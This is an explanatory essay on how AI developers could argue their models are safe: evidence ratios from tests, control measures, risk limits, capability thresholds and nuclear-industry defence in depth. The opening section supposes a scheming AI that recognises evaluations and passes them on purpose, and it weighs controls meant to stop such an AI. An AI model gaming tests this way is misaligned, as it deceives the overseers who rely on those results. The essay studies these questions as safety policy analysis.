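Suppose AIs that are not scheming pass a certain test 98% of the time. A pass is evidence of about 12 to 1 that an AI is not scheming only if scheming AIs pass no more than 8% of the time. But an AI that recognises the test can pass on purpose. If scheming AIs pass half the time, a pass is evidence of only about 2 to 1. The developer would then need four such tests to reach 12 to 1, and scheming AIs' results on them would have to be independent. Independence is unlikely, because an AI that recognises one test can probably recognise the others.

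The developer could instead argue that controls would stop a scheming AI from causing a catastrophe. If the chance of scheming is 3%, the controls could fail at most one time in 12 for the risk to be acceptable. Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps a 40% chance that the company couldn't reduce the risk even tenfold and stay competitive. That reduction would still leave a risk of 0.3%, which is slightly too high, and the calculation doesn't include other dangers such as theft of the AI.

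The 3% is Greenblatt's judgement, and the strength of evidence needed depends heavily on it. Someone who starts at 10% needs evidence of 44 to 1, while someone who starts at 0.75% needs only 3 to 1. With a bound, the developer could avoid choosing a number by assuming that the AI is scheming. But the controls could then fail at most one time in 400 instead of one in 12, so their failure rate would have to be about 33 times lower.

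### What critics of AI safety cases want

The critics want different things. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, want AI companies to publish probabilities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the essay, but the views are the writers' own. They reviewed five developers' frameworks, in versions from early 2025 or before, and found that none had a process for estimating total risk or stated how much risk was acceptable once safeguards were in place.

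Without such figures, Collman and colleagues argue, a company implicitly treats any danger that its framework leaves out as negligible. Anthropic's framework, for example, required a compelling case that no threat it had left out posed a substantial risk. Yet its commitments did not cover highly persuasive AI, because Anthropic did not yet understand it well enough. Collman and colleagues would have accepted this omission if Anthropic had argued that the risk was below some percentage, but not on the grounds that the company did not understand the risk.

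Collman and colleagues argue that companies should publish numbers even if they are wrong, partly so that others can dispute them. They expect honest figures to show that the risk is far too high, and think companies avoid publishing them for that reason. Their complaint still applies to Anthropic's risk labels, such as "very low". But a precise percentage can make a company seem to know more than it does, unless it comes with a range as wide as the disagreement among experts.

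Unknown dangers are the hardest to quantify. Collman and colleagues point to the petroleum industry, which distinguishes hazards a company had formally documented from those it had not, and investigates incidents partly to document more of them. An AI developer could use similar records to roughly correct its risk estimate for unknown dangers. If 3 of its last 10 incidents came from dangers missing from its list, it could multiply its estimate for the listed dangers by 10/7, or about 1.4. This assumes that the list omits causes of catastrophes as often as causes of small incidents, and that unlisted dangers are no more harmful than listed ones. The correction is better than none, though both assumptions could be badly wrong.

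In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Greenblatt argues that asking researchers to show why a model is safe encourages them to think like advocates, especially if the company would go ahead anyway. He would prefer companies to publish risk reports that collect the best evidence for and against danger, including incidents, security failures and the views of employees. Outside experts would review each report and say whether the company had removed anything important.

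Greenblatt considers the objection that this gives up too much, because companies can avoid looking for evidence of danger, so it matters whether the default conclusion is "they can't show it's safe" or "nobody has shown it's dangerous". He agrees that the burden of proof should be on developers. But he expects emphasising safety cases to produce bad ones, and doubts that pointing out their flaws would trigger strong action. He suggests including a safety case in the risk report, where reviewers can criticise it.

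Events since then support both sides. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause, which fits Greenblatt's view that companies would not stop. But OpenAI slowed work on Astra that August because it could not rule out a dangerous capability. A failure to show safety can therefore change what a company does, at least for a few weeks.

Risk reports can still have vague conclusions. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Anthropic's Sam Bowman reports that reviewers of the company's first misalignment risk report disagreed with some details but agreed that it showed a very low risk. Readers cannot tell whether the reviewers all had the same probability in mind.

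Feakins and colleagues think Greenblatt has identified a fault in how AI researchers use safety cases, not in safety cases themselves. Safety engineers call a case that merely confirms a decision "paper safety". In good practice, they first list the hazards, then remove or reduce each one and record the remaining risk. A named person must then decide whether to accept that risk. Researchers writing about AI safety cases have mostly started with a few catastrophic capabilities instead. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal in an AI system is a hazard from the start, or becomes one only when it could cause billions of dollars of damage.

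A record kept throughout development is probably harder to slant than an argument written just before release. But the Nimrod safety case came from an established safety-engineering culture and still became a paperwork exercise, so borrowing the industry's methods won't solve the problem unless someone has both the power and the motive to reject a bad case.

Feakins and colleagues also recommend the British principle of keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, which requires a company to keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. They hope this will help with existential risks, whose severity seems infinite, so that even a tiny probability would outweigh everything else. ALARP doesn't help on its own, because if the harm is infinite, no cost of reducing it is disproportionate, and if it is finite, the company needs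 an estimate of how much risk each safeguard removes.

### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes using both kinds of argument. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use a risk model to find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that limit, and set its capability threshold there. It would make decisions mainly by comparing test results with this threshold, because tests are more reliable than risk estimates. The risk limit would also inform decisions directly but would not settle them.

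Suppose a company decides that a model may add at most $100 million a year to expected damage from cyberattacks. Its risk model predicts $25 million a year for an AI that scores 40 on a benchmark, doubling with every 10 points above that. The capability threshold would then be a score of 60. If the risk model's estimates are ten times too low, the threshold should have been about 27, and if they are ten times too high, about 93. The company could apply the threshold of 60 consistently and still be far from its intended level of risk. But outsiders could see where the 60 came from and dispute the reasoning, which they can't do when a company simply chooses a score.

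Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. It also gives the company a reason to make its estimates too low, which Koessler and colleagues note would be easy because risk estimates are subjective. One remedy they suggest is to give different assessors different stages of a biological attack, so that no single assessor estimates the total. Each assessor would need to assume that the earlier stages had succeeded, since multiplying separate averages can understate the risk when the stages are related.

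People also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues uses a limit of one in ten million, which is within that range but 10,000 times more lenient than the strictest standard.

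Many industries use two limits on risk. In the UK nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between these limits, the operator has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. A bound of one in two million would show that the risk was broadly acceptable without any estimate. A bound of one in 50,000 would rule out an unacceptable risk, but the operator would still have to decide whether further safeguards were worth their cost. If the true risk was 100 times lower than the bound, an operator who used the bound to value a safeguard could overstate its benefit a hundredfold.

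### Keeping margins beside the risk figure

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses risk estimates but does not rely on them alone. It has described a framework that combines probabilistic criteria, which limit how often accidents of a given severity may happen, with deterministic criteria, which apply regardless of the estimated probability. The framework keeps defence in depth as a fundamental requirement, including safety margins and successive measures to prevent an accident or limit the damage.

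The reason is doubt about the estimates. The NRC's history of defence in depth records several descriptions of the practice as compensation for uncertainty in probabilistic analyses and for whatever they leave out. Regulators also check that a risk assessment is good enough before they use it. NRC's *RG 1.174, Rev. 3*, refers plant owners to separate guidance on the quality of risk assessments, which endorses a standard written by two engineering societies. AI developers have no comparable standard, so they have more reason than plant owners to keep safeguards that do not depend on the estimate.

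A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a developer estimates the chance of a serious accident at 0.1%, but there is a 5% chance that the analysis has missed something important, in which case the chance of an accident is 20%. The total risk is then about 1.1%. An extra layer of containment that stops nine accidents in ten would reduce the total by almost one percentage point. If the developer considered only the 0.1%, the layer would appear to reduce the risk by 0.09 percentage points, about one-eleventh as much, and might seem too expensive. The layer provides the larger benefit only if it still works in the situations that the analysis missed.
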